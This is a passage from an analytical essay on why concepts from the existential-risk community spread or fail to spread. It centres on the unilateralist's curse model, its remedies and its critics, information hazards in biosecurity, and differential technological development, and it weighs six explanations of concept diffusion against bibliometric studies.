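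Bostrom himself notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. He quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz on "secrecy insiders", who gain power and status from access to secrets and so come to see publication as a threat. Kantrowitz thought that even a country concerned only with its military strength would do better with openness, at least in peacetime.

Biosecurity offers grounds for this suspicion. Millett told the National Academies that many developing countries suspect the United States of raising dual-use concerns to protect its lead in the life sciences. In the botulinum case, withholding the sequence also kept rival laboratories from working on the toxin. Lewis and colleagues quote a later commentary warning that it is unethical to obstruct competitors for professional or commercial reasons. The discoverers may have had no such motive, but the people best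 placed to judge their decision did not have the withheld data.

The usual reply is that recognising an information hazard doesn't commit anyone to secrecy. Bostrom writes that the best response is often to do nothing, because information has such large benefits and ignorance has its own dangers. People can also choose not to look for certain information. When the danger comes from knowing only part of the truth, publishing more may be the remedy.

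His typology even contains an argument for openness. A norm hazard is the risk that information will weaken a valuable social norm, and he suggests that avoiding this kind of hazard may be the strongest reason for an uncompromising commitment to free inquiry. If scientists make convenient exceptions to honest reporting, the habit may not survive. However, he doesn't say whether this outweighs the case for restricting dangerous research. The EA Forum's entry doesn't settle the question either, since it makes the right amount of suppression depend on people's moral views and on what suppression would achieve.

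This reply works well against the charge that the definition itself favours secrecy, but it is less convincing about how people will use the term. Once someone labels a result a hazard, colleagues who want to publish it have to argue that it is safe, and they may look reckless for trying. The label also doesn't settle who should decide when scientists disagree, including when one would publish against the judgement of the rest.

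Independent review is an obvious safeguard but difficult to arrange. Tim Stearns, a Stanford biologist, told the National Academies that relatively few practising scientists have the background to assess this kind of research. Some reliance on a small group of experts is therefore hard to avoid. Under RAND's framework, an independent panel can advise on difficult cases, but the organisation's own leaders make the final decision.

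Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions keep records of their decisions and consider publishing anonymous case summaries or overall statistics. Outsiders could then see how often an institution withholds information without seeing the information itself, but they still wouldn't know whether the fears were justified. In the botulinum case, that became clear only when other laboratories had the strain and could test it.

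## The unilateralist's curse

If five laboratories independently make the same dangerous discovery and four keep it secret, the caution of those four achieves nothing if the fifth publishes. In a 2016 paper, Bostrom and colleagues call this kind of problem the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic actor decides for everybody.

The clearest historical example in "The Unilateralist's Curse" is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for some hunting and "a touch of home". Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

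Other examples are harder to judge. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* figured out and published how a hydrogen bomb works, a secret that probably only four governments knew. Its staff thought secrecy shielded nuclear policy from public scrutiny, and that this harm outweighed the risk of helping more countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to tell whether publishing was a mistake.

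### The model

N actors are considering the same project, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Nobody knows the project's true value, V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error that is independent of the others' errors, and an actor goes ahead if her estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact bad, the chance that a given actor misjudges it as good is

p = 1 − F(−V*),

where F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. The project fails to happen only if all N actors judge it correctly, so it happens with probability

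P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a project has a true value of −1 and actors' estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, an actor goes ahead only if her error is greater than 1. The probability of that, p, is about 16%. With five actors, the probability that at least one goes ahead, P, is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

None of these actors is selfish or biased, since each is as likely to underestimate the project as to overestimate it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about why large groups can judge well. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. The highest of five estimates averages about 1.16 standard deviations too high, enough to make a project worth −1 look slightly worthwhile.

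Errors in the other direction do much less damage. If the project is worth +1, a single actor would wrongly hold back 16% of the time, but the chance that all five would do so is 0.16^5, or about 1 in 10,000. The freedom to act alone therefore has a benefit that the word "curse" doesn't convey.

With errors of this size, the curse mostly affects mildly bad projects. The chance that at least one of five actors would go ahead with a project worth −3 is less than 1%. But if the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the probability is 58% again, and the loss is three times as large. Errors may well be this large for unprecedented disasters. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that the curse is worse for such risks because there is little data on them, so people have to rely on models, and different models lead to very different conclusions.

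### Shared errors and vetoes

The formula assumes independent errors, but scientists in one field read the same papers and often make the same mistakes. If all five actors made exactly the same error, they would behave like one person, and the bad project would happen 16% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two actors' errors, the probability is about 41% for five actors and 54% for ten. Correlated errors make the curse weaker than in the basic model, but they also make some of the remedies less effective, because people who share a mistake will often repeat it when they vote.

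If all five actors have to agree, so each has a veto, a project worth −1 almost never happens, but a project worth +1 goes ahead only 42% of the time. The United Nations Security Council works this way, since any of its five permanent members can block a resolution. Bostrom and colleagues count such cases as the same curse in reverse, although they accept that some vetoes simply reflect national interests.

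If all five can act but one of them can also stop the others, only her judgement matters, because she will carry out the project if she likes it and block it if she doesn't. The probability that it goes ahead then falls to 16%. A singleton would have this power to stop others anywhere in the world.

### The winner's curse in auctions

The model adapts an older idea from auction theory. Suppose ten companies bid for an oil field that would be worth $100 million to any of them, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest estimate will on average be about $115 million. A company that bids its full estimate will therefore tend to win when it has overestimated the field's value, and lose money. This is called the winner's curse. A rational bidder avoids it by estimating what the field is probably worth if her estimate is the highest, and bidding less.

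People often fail to make this kind of adjustment. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports the results of a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which a buyer made an offer to a better-informed seller. In one version, the average bid was 3.78, when standard theory predicted about 3.00. In another, buyers bid 0.74 instead of about 1.00. In a third, where theory predicted neither overbidding nor underbidding, they bid 2.03 instead of about 2.00. A better explanation than eagerness to win alone is that buyers ignored what the seller's acceptance implied about the object's value, since eagerness would not account for the low bids in the second version.

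The two curses differ in who is harmed by the mistake. A company that overpays loses its own money, so it has a strong reason to be more careful next time. Austin's rabbits harmed farmers all over Australia, and nobody could learn from the mistake in time to prevent that harm.

### Deliberating, adjusting and deferring

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and consider several ways to put it into practice. Under this principle, people who could act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias. The table shows how often five actors with independent errors would go ahead under different rules.

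| Rule | Project worth −1 | Project worth +1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone acts on her own estimate | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Everyone acts only on an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| The group acts on its average estimate | 1% | 99% |

Averaging all the estimates works best, which supports the first remedy, that the actors talk to each other. But they may not know who the others are, and people often still disagree after a full discussion. If they disagree about whether to release dangerous information, sharing that information with everyone who might have an opinion could itself cause the harm.

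The second remedy is for each actor to adjust her own estimate, as a careful bidder does. Her decision makes a difference only if nobody else would go ahead, so she should estimate the project's value on the assumption that everyone else has judged it not worth doing. In practice, this means setting a higher threshold for going ahead. If the values of possible projects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two actors, 1 for four and about 1.13 for five.

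*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online essay, emphasises that the original result depends on actors who don't make this adjustment. It disputes the popular view that even rational altruists do more harm as their number grows, but accepts that the formal result is correct and that Bostrom and colleagues knew most of this. In the table, adjustment cuts the chance of the bad project from 58% to 8%, which supports the essay's main point. However, pooling information is still better, and the adjustment requires a good guess about how many others could act and how they will reason. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this.

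Sometimes the best adjustment is to act at random. In their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues imagine that each actor privately sees a red or green light, and that green is right 75% of the time. Suppose there are five actors, half of all projects are good, and the lights are equally reliable for good and bad projects. If everyone acts on green, 76% of bad projects happen. If each actor instead acts on a random 43% of green lights, the share of bad projects that happen drops to 43%, while the share of good projects that happen drops from 99.9% to 86%. Acting at random is therefore better overall if good and bad projects matter equally, though a laboratory seems unlikely to decide at random whether to publish.

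The third remedy is to defer to the group when acting, even while still disagreeing with it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the group's bias, although it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. More realistically, people can follow existing laws and customs, hold a vote, or imagine how a vote would go and act accordingly. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until the following year, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines.

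It isn't obvious who should vote. A vote among those able to carry out a project leaves out the millions it might affect. It also leaves out anyone who decided years ago that the project was a bad idea and so never acquired the ability, which biases the vote in favour of going ahead. National laws don't solve the problem for global projects, because the most permissive country can still go ahead.

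### What conformity would have prevented

Many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their peers. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study that revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most of the others with access presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote among his colleagues and followed the result, he would have kept quiet.

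The 2013 working paper also discussed Galileo. On its principle, he should perhaps have stopped promoting the view that the Earth goes round the Sun when the Catholic Church told him to, an implication Bostrom and colleagues called "embarrassing" for their argument. In the 2016 version, they left out the example but kept the general objection, and they admitted that conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this admission against them.

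Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse usefully offset their deference. If so, the principle could make matters worse wherever people are still too deferential. They suspect, however, that scientists today need less encouragement to act independently, since they win prizes for being first.

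The working paper also suggests that humanity may have been lucky. If most unilateral acts were in effect the same bet on science and innovation, their good results count as one win rather than hundreds. This is possible, but the historical record would then be nearly useless as evidence for either side.

The reply about Ellsberg is that the imaginary vote should have included more people, among them the American public. Another reply comes from the model's assumption that everyone has the same goal and people disagree only because of random error. Ellsberg could reasonably suspect that officials who had planned or defended the war cared about their careers or the government's reputation, which would make their silence much weaker evidence that leaking was wrong. Allowing for such motives makes the principle more plausible but also easier to evade, because almost anyone who wants to act alone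 can find a reason to doubt other people's motives.

Armstrong accepts the argument but thinks society already handles many such cases. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually send it for further testing, because later stages exist to catch bad drugs. Most new businesses fail, but an economy benefits from people who overestimate their chances. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, where no later check will catch the mistake. In the 1920s, for instance, governments were not equipped to stop the harm from lead in petrol.

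### Pre-emptive action as a last resort

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom defended some unilateral action to prevent an existential catastrophe. He argued that it may be impossible for all states to agree in time, so a powerful country or coalition might have to act first, even against another state's sovereignty.

The two positions are formally compatible. Under the principle of conformity, people should act alone less often but may still do so sometimes, and a strike may be the only way to stop a reckless state from deciding for everyone. Few countries could carry out such a strike, and each potential actor needs to make a smaller adjustment when there are fewer of them.

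In practice they conflict more. Each country judges for itself whether an attack is a "last resort", and the most alarmed country will reach that judgement first. Suppose ten countries could strike, and each has an independent 2% chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance of at least one unnecessary attack is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Someone who accepts both papers should want a much higher standard of evidence for a pre-emptive strike than a country would set from its own estimate alone. The 2016 paper does not cite the earlier one.

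### Experiments on unilateral decisions

The model predicts that people will act too often only if they don't adjust their estimates. *It Only Takes One* (Joshua Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges responded to hypothetical scenarios, while members of the public played economic games. In each case, everyone had the same goal but different information.

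Participants often went ahead when their own information made an action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they also disliked being solely responsible for an unexpectedly bad outcome, so they sometimes didn't take actions that looked worthwhile. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted too often. Fear of responsibility reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

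That exception covers some of the cases that worry people most, such as a handful of governments considering a pre-emptive strike, all of which would know how much was at stake. These results suggest that the danger is greater where many people can act and the possible harm isn't obvious to them. Still, scenarios and games can't reproduce the career rewards for publishing first or the political pressure on a government, either of which might outweigh the fear of blame.

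### Has the concept spread?

There is little evidence that the term has spread outside its original community. The original paper appeared in *Social Epistemology*, a philosophy journal, and the published reply came from Armstrong, who was also at Oxford and had written a technical report on the curse for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2012. The term is well established inside the community. The EA Forum's entry on it (2022) uses some of the paper's examples, including rabbits and geoengineering.

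The best-known application is to pathogen research. A Canadian team built the horsepox virus from DNA fragments ordered by mail. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is related to smallpox, and critics feared the work would help someone recreate that virus. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Gregory Lewis (2018) asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. The article appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which is widely read by people who work on nuclear and biological threats. But Lewis gave the Future of Humanity Institute as his affiliation the following year, so this is another example of an insider writing for outsiders.

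The case fits the concept fairly well. Other researchers could perhaps have made the virus but chose not to. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) reported that two leading journals rejected the paper before *PLOS One* published it. This may have been a second instance of the curse, in which the most permissive journal decided for all of them. However, journals reject papers for many reasons, so the rejections don't show that the editors thought the work was dangerous.

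The 2024 experiments are better evidence of uptake, because most of the researchers were at New York University, Berkeley and other institutions outside the original community. The researchers use the term and test the idea directly. But one of them, Lucius Caviola, was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which also issued the working paper.

Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight, for instance with sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere. Gene drives make a chosen gene spread through a wild population much faster than normal inheritance allows. The 2016 paper uses both as examples, so the literature on them is a natural place to look for the term. Preliminary searches found much discussion of unilateral action in both fields and no use of "unilateralist's curse", but the searches were too limited to show that the term is absent.

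The term may be rare partly because these fields already had their own vocabulary. Grieger, Wiener and Kuzma (2024), in *Improving risk governance strategies via learning*, compare the two technologies and warn about "unilateral deployment". People were already using "unilateral" for one-sided disarmament in the 1920s. The older word covers a country that knows others object and goes ahead anyway, perhaps out of self-interest, whereas the curse can arise without selfishness or contempt for other people's views.

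The choice of remedy depends on why a country would act alone. Grieger and colleagues recommend shared monitoring of geoengineering, partly because early warning could deter a country from doing so. Deterrence makes sense against a country that puts its own interests first, but a well-meaning country that has overestimated the benefits might change its mind if it saw everyone else's estimates.

Self-propagating gene drives also fit the model better than sulphate injection does. A gene drive could spread after a single release, so one actor's mistake may be enough. Sulphate particles stay in the upper atmosphere for only a year or two, so a country would have to keep replacing them, which gives others time to object. However, a sudden stop could cause rapid warming if greenhouse gases had continued to rise.

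Economists have another concept for geoengineering, the "free driver", which Martin Weitzman set out in a 2015 article, proposing a voting rule to deal with the problem. Cooling the planet would be so cheap that the country that wants the most cooling could set the temperature for everyone. Suppose three countries want 0, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees of cooling. The third can provide 1.5 degrees on its own, and the other two have to accept it. The most extreme actor also decides in the unilateralist's curse, but the free driver may understand the effects perfectly and prefer a cooler climate, so sharing information would not help. Economists who discuss the free driver are therefore not using the idea of Bostrom and colleagues under another name.

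The concept would also apply naturally to the release of AI model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A developer that publishes them can't recall the copies, and if several developers have similar models, the least worried one decides whether everyone gets access. The preliminary searches did not cover this subject, so it is still unclear whether AI researchers outside the original community use the term for it.

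## Explanations of why some concepts cross disciplines

At least six factors could explain why biosecurity specialists talk about information hazards while hardly anyone outside the original community talks about maxipok. Each explanation sounds plausible for some of the concepts, so it helps to ask what evidence would count against it.

| Explanation | Concepts spread when... | Finding that would refute it |
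| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral premise | people can use them without accepting a contested moral view | Concepts that require such a view spread just as often |
| Decision | they help with a decision that someone has the authority to make | Concepts with no such use enter official procedures just as often |
| Missing term | the receiving field has no word for the same thing | Fields adopt new terms just as readily when they already have one |
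| Plain name | readers can guess the meaning from the name | Opaque names spread just as far |
| Carriers | members of the community publish in the field's own journals | Concepts that insiders bring to a field do no better there than the rest |
| Reputation | outsiders respect the authors | Uptake stays the same when the authors' reputation rises or falls |

These are claims about tendencies, so a single exception refutes none of them. Exceptions do show that some of the explanations can't work alone.

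The concept of a singleton needs no moral premise, because one can ask whether a singleton will form without wanting it to. But it has barely spread. "Sustainable development" depends on a debatable view of what we owe future generations, yet governments have written it into treaties and laws since a United Nations commission popularised it in 1987. A moral premise may seriously hinder a concept's spread only when officials would be embarrassed to defend it, as they might be with the value of lives around distant stars.

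The decision explanation accounts better for which concepts organizations use in practice than for which terms scholars adopt. RAND has to decide whether to publish its reports, so a concept that helps with this is clearly useful there. But scholars adopt many terms that don't help anyone make decisions, such as "dark energy". The unilateralist's curse doesn't fit the explanation neatly, because it arises where no one has the authority to decide for the whole group. However, a single laboratory or journal can still use the concept to set itself a higher standard.

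Biosecurity is a problem for the explanation that concepts spread to fields that lack a term for them, since the field already had "dual-use research of concern" when "information hazard" arrived. The older term may have left out dangerous reports, but almost any two terms differ somewhere, so a defender of this explanation could find a gap whenever a new term caught on. A fair test would require listing a field's gaps before the new term appeared.

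### A study of 56,540 new terms

*How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) examines which new ideas catch on, using the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles in the Web of Science, a database of academic journals. An algorithm picked out phrases that work as units, such as "social capital". The researchers kept the 56,540 terms that first appeared in 1993 or later and counted how many articles used each one every year until 2016. The average was about 21 articles a year, and the highest was 4,703.

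Their statistical model predicts how many articles will use a term next year from its circumstances this year. It controls for factors including the term's age, its fields and the standing of the journals. The table shows the change in the number of articles next year associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each of the six main measures.

| Measure | Change in articles |
| --- | --- |
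| The term keeps appearing with the same established concepts | +53% |
| Those concepts belong to a closely connected topic | +25% |
| Those concepts are prominent | +15% |
| The authors who use the term have worked with one another | −15% |
| The authors are prominent | +5% |
| The same authors keep using the term | +2% |

If a term were one standard deviation better than average on each of the four largest, these figures would imply about 2.6 times as many articles.

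The researchers measure consistency by comparing the concepts that appear with a term in successive years. Suppose a term appears with "pathogen" in 8 articles and with "privacy" in 2. If the counts are 16 and 4 the next year, the score is 1, because the proportions haven't changed. If they are instead 2 and 8, the score is (8 × 2 + 2 × 8) ÷ (8² + 2²), or 0.47.

"Gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, shows how these measures change as a term succeeds. In 1999 it appeared with seven other concepts in an article by 11 authors. By 2016 it was appearing in 907 articles a year by 6,154 authors, and its consistency had risen from 0.51 to 0.98.

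The apparent effects of consistency and of unconnected authors may partly mean that popular terms stay popular, because the model doesn't control for how many articles use the term in the current year. Popularity itself may raise both measures. A term that appears in two articles a year will probably have different neighbours each time, whereas the differences average out over 900 articles. Similarly, the co-authors of a single paper have all worked together by definition, but 6,154 people can't all have done so. Cheng and colleagues got similar results using measures from two or three years earlier, but popularity can last that long too.

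The results still bear on two of the six explanations. They suggest that a small group of insiders can't expect to achieve much just by continuing to promote their own term, since terms did better when people who had never worked together used them. On this evidence, the experiments on the unilateralist's curse by researchers at New York University and Berkeley are a better sign for that term than another paper from Oxford would be. The results give less support to the plain-name explanation, since an opaque name is evidently no great obstacle when people need the thing it refers to. The successful terms include "smartphone", which almost explains itself, but also "CRISPR", an acronym for a gene-editing method, and "Bluetooth", the name of a medieval Danish king.

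The study offers little evidence about the other explanations, because it didn't measure whether a term depends on a moral premise, helps with an official decision or competes with an older word. It also counts articles in any field, so 900 articles in genetics count for more than 50 spread over ten disciplines. The model includes spread across disciplines only as a control, and an increase of one standard deviation in that spread is associated with about 32% more articles the following year. The method also misses ideas that spread under another name, and the word "singleton" was far too old to count as new in 1993.

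In *Marginalized and Overlooked?*, a later large study of biomedical researchers' networks, Cheng and Weinberg (2025) found that scientists underuse important new ideas from women, partly because women have fewer connections. This supports the carriers explanation, since it suggests that a good idea can fail to spread because its author knows too few people. In the 2023 study, however, terms with a higher share of female authors did very slightly better. The two results are compatible because the 2023 study counted everyone who used a term, not only the person who introduced it.

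### Boundary objects

The carriers explanation leaves out what a concept must be like for different groups to want it. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) offers an answer based on the early history of a zoology museum at Berkeley, from 1907 to 1939.

The museum depended on people with different aims. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about how the environment shapes evolution. Its founder and patron, Annie Alexander, wanted to preserve a record of Californian wildlife. Amateur collectors enjoyed camping trips and adding to their own collections, while trappers wanted money. Star and Griesemer argue that these people could cooperate without agreeing, because they shared what they call boundary objects. A boundary object is "plastic enough to adapt to local needs" but stable enough for every group to recognise it as the same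 thing.

Maps of California are a simple example. The amateurs' maps showed trails and campsites, and the biologists' showed ecological zones, but both had the same outline. The idea of a species also worked this way. It doesn't describe any single specimen exactly, and Star and Griesemer think people could adapt it to local use because it was fairly vague.

"Information hazard" in some respects resembles what Star and Griesemer call a boundary object, a concept that is loosely defined in common use and tightly defined in local use. RAND and AI researchers have each narrowed Bostrom's loose definition to suit their own work. However, the people around the museum that Star and Griesemer studied were exchanging specimens and had to keep their categories compatible. Biosecurity specialists and AI researchers mostly use "information hazard" separately, so they have less reason to notice when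 its meanings diverge.

Vague objects were also only half of the explanation for the museum's success. The other half was Grinnell's strict methods, including a form that collectors had to fill in for each animal. RAND's questionnaire for project leaders is more like that form than like Bostrom's typology. Without similar methods, a vague concept may not be much use to anyone. The singleton, for example, is at least as vague as "information hazard" but seems to have gained little from its vagueness.

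### Does vagueness help?

Political scientists have a less favourable view of vagueness. Gerring (1999), in *What Makes a Concept Good?*, lists eight criteria for concepts in social science:

- familiarity, or how well the concept fits existing usage
- resonance, or whether the term sticks in the mind
- parsimony, for both the term and its definition
- coherence, or how well the defining attributes belong together
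- differentiation from neighbouring concepts
- depth, or how many further properties the instances share
- usefulness in theories
- usefulness within a field of related concepts

The criteria often conflict, so Gerring treats choosing a concept as a series of trade-offs. A catchy new word, for example, may have resonance but lack familiarity.

"Maxipok" is short, but it is an invented word, and Gerring regards invented words as the greatest violation of familiarity. The words in "technological maturity" are so familiar that engineers will think they already know what the term means, which makes it poorly differentiated. The singleton concept lacks coherence because its instances have little in common beyond the ability to solve global coordination problems. "Unilateralist's curse" probably has the most resonance, since many readers will know the winner's curse.

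These criteria describe good concepts, which aren't necessarily the ones that spread. Gerring's main example is "ideology", for which scholars have proposed at least 35 attributes, some contradictory. Academics have spent decades trying to replace the word, and he thinks it survives partly because "belief-system" is longer and duller. Howie and Bagnall (2020), in *A Criterial Framework for Concept Evaluation in Social Practice and Scholarship*, propose another eight criteria. These include parsimony and resonance, as Gerring's do, but add clarity, a criterion "ideology" would fail badly.

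A concept can also spread so widely that it stops being useful. The sociologist Joel Best points out that once people call nearly every family dysfunctional, "dysfunctional family" means little more than "family". He adds that people began to mean very different things by "social construction" as it moved from sociology into the humanities, the natural sciences and popular discussion. Ambiguity doesn't seem to stop scholars from using an idea, though. *Strategic Ambiguity in the Social Sciences* notes that ambiguous theories persist in the social sciences and that precise, formal ones remain rare.

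The finding that consistency matters most for a term's growth does not necessarily contradict the argument for useful vagueness, because the consistency score measures how steadily a term appears with the same concepts, not how precisely it is defined. If "information hazard" appears with "pathogen" in 10 articles and "privacy" in 10, and then in 20 of each, it scores a perfect 1 despite having two meanings. The score also ignores concepts that appear with the term for the first time, so entering a new field does not lower a term's score that year. A loose definition might therefore help a term enter a field, and steady use there might then help it grow. Cheng and colleagues similarly suggest that a successful idea may become akin to a boundary object.

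Vagueness probably helps a term spread while making the original idea less likely to spread with it. Outsiders can adopt a loose term more easily because they don't have to accept everything it originally meant, so its appearance in their papers is weaker evidence that they learned anything from its author.

### Reputation before and after 2022

Two events caused most of the damage to the community's reputation. On 11 November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's best-known donors, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. In January 2023, Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had used a racial slur and claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

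Maxipok, the singleton and technological maturity had failed to spread before Torres's essays attacking longtermism appeared in 2021 and before FTX collapsed, so neither event can have caused the failure. By the time of the collapse, maxipok had been in print for 20 years, the singleton essay for about 17 and the main paper on technological maturity for nine.

Reputation explains just as little. Scientific American reported on a model in which an idea's spread depended on the prestige of the institution it came from. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset concluded that some quite good ideas may begin at mid-ranked universities. Such prestige might explain why people noticed Bostrom's work at all, but it can't explain why one of his terms did better than another, because he wrote nearly all the founding texts at Oxford and the earliest at Yale. His greater fame after the success of *Superintelligence*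 in 2014 also did little to spread the concept of the singleton, though the book discusses it at length.

Damage to Bostrom's reputation could still affect whether his concepts spread to other disciplines, but the evidence so far is mixed. RAND's 2025 framework still credits him for its definition, two years after the email became public. *Superintelligence Strategy*, from the same year, cites none of his work, though possibly for other reasons.

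The scandals may also gradually reduce the number of people who bring the community's concepts to other fields. FTX had been funding longtermist projects, and that funding ended suddenly when the company collapsed. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. If fewer of the community's terms reach other fields over the next decade, it will be hard to tell whether outsiders distrusted the ideas or never met anyone who used the terms.

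### Differential technological development

Differential technological development is a useful comparison with maxipok because both concepts appear in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks. It means trying to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect us from other technologies. Bostrom thought it was probably impossible to prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For instance, he wanted defences against nanotechnology to be in place before many independent powers could attack with it.

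Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 15, and that each undefended year carries a 2% risk of disaster. The total risk is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%. If researchers develop the defence three years sooner, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4%. Delaying both technologies by a decade would leave the total risk at about 10%, because there would still be five undefended years.

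In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors restated the concept as a principle of responsible innovation, a field that studies how to steer research towards socially desirable ends. They argued that the field had mostly tried to shape technologies one at a time, and that governments should also consider how one technology changes the risks of another. Their working paper covers safer designs, defences and low-risk substitutes, and cites policies that favour low-emission energy as a precedent. They acknowledged that the principle requires some ability to predict a technology's effects and to influence its timing.

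Sandbrink's co-authors included Anders Sandberg and Allan Dafoe, who had both worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, so the paper is a case of insiders addressing another field. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to an outsider, although he has donated to existential-risk organisations. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, and said that the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. He emphasises speeding up defences much more than slowing down dangerous technologies. He also prefers defences that don't concentrate power, a condition absent from Bostrom's definition.

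It is unclear whether any government has adopted the principle under either name. Many governments favour safer technologies, but they were subsidising wind and solar power long before Sandbrink's paper, so these policies don't show that the principle influenced them.

The comparison with maxipok gives some support to the moral-premise and decision explanations. Almost anyone can agree that a defence should arrive before the weapon, whatever they think about the far future. Research funders also choose every year which technologies to support, so they can apply the principle in those decisions. Maxipok gives officials less specific guidance. Both concepts come from the same paper, so reputation can't explain the difference between them.

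But the concept already had both advantages in 2002, and the restatement for responsible innovation came 20 years later. By then, insiders had written a paper for that field, which fits the carriers explanation. People had also lived through a pandemic and seen rapid progress in AI, which made the danger of developing technologies in the wrong order easier to imagine. None of the six explanations allows for events like these, and they may matter more than anything about the concept itself.

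The plain-name explanation fits this case poorly, because brevity and resonance seem to have mattered more than clarity. "Differential technological development" describes its meaning fairly well but is very hard to say. Buterin's readers in the technology industry took up "d/acc", which is impossible to understand without an explanation. The name plays on "e/acc", the name of a movement that wants to accelerate technology in general, so those readers would have recognized the reference.

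### How much six concepts can show

These explanations overlap too much for a handful of cases to separate them. "Information hazard" has a fairly plain name, needs no contested moral premise, helps with decisions about publication, and was brought to a biosecurity audience by insiders. Because it had all these advantages, its success is weak evidence for any one of them. Maxipok does show that publishing in a field's own journal is not enough, because Bostrom himself introduced it to policy specialists in *Global Policy* and they still didn't adopt it.

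Three of the cases also share an author, Sandberg, who co-wrote the papers on the unilateralist's curse, the 2019 article on information hazards in biotechnology, and the restatement of differential technological development. If he is unusually good at working with other fields, the three cases may amount to only one piece of evidence for the carriers explanation.

Lucky matches also become more likely if an explanation is allowed one mistake. If separate coin tosses decided whether each explanation predicted that each of the six concepts would spread or stay, a given explanation would have a 7/64 chance, or about 11%, of getting at least five right. With six explanations, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (57/64)^6, or about 50%. Someone who adjusts the descriptions of the concepts after seeing which ones spread will do better still.

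Differential technological development also has this problem, since it is an interesting test case only because it seems to have spread a little. A much larger sample would help. *Introduction*, an overview of digital methods for studying concepts, describes a 2025 study in which Gerring and Cojocaru examined how contested 383 concepts are. Someone could do a similar study of the existential-risk community by listing all the terms it has coined, including the forgotten ones, and rating them on the six explanations before checking where each term spread.
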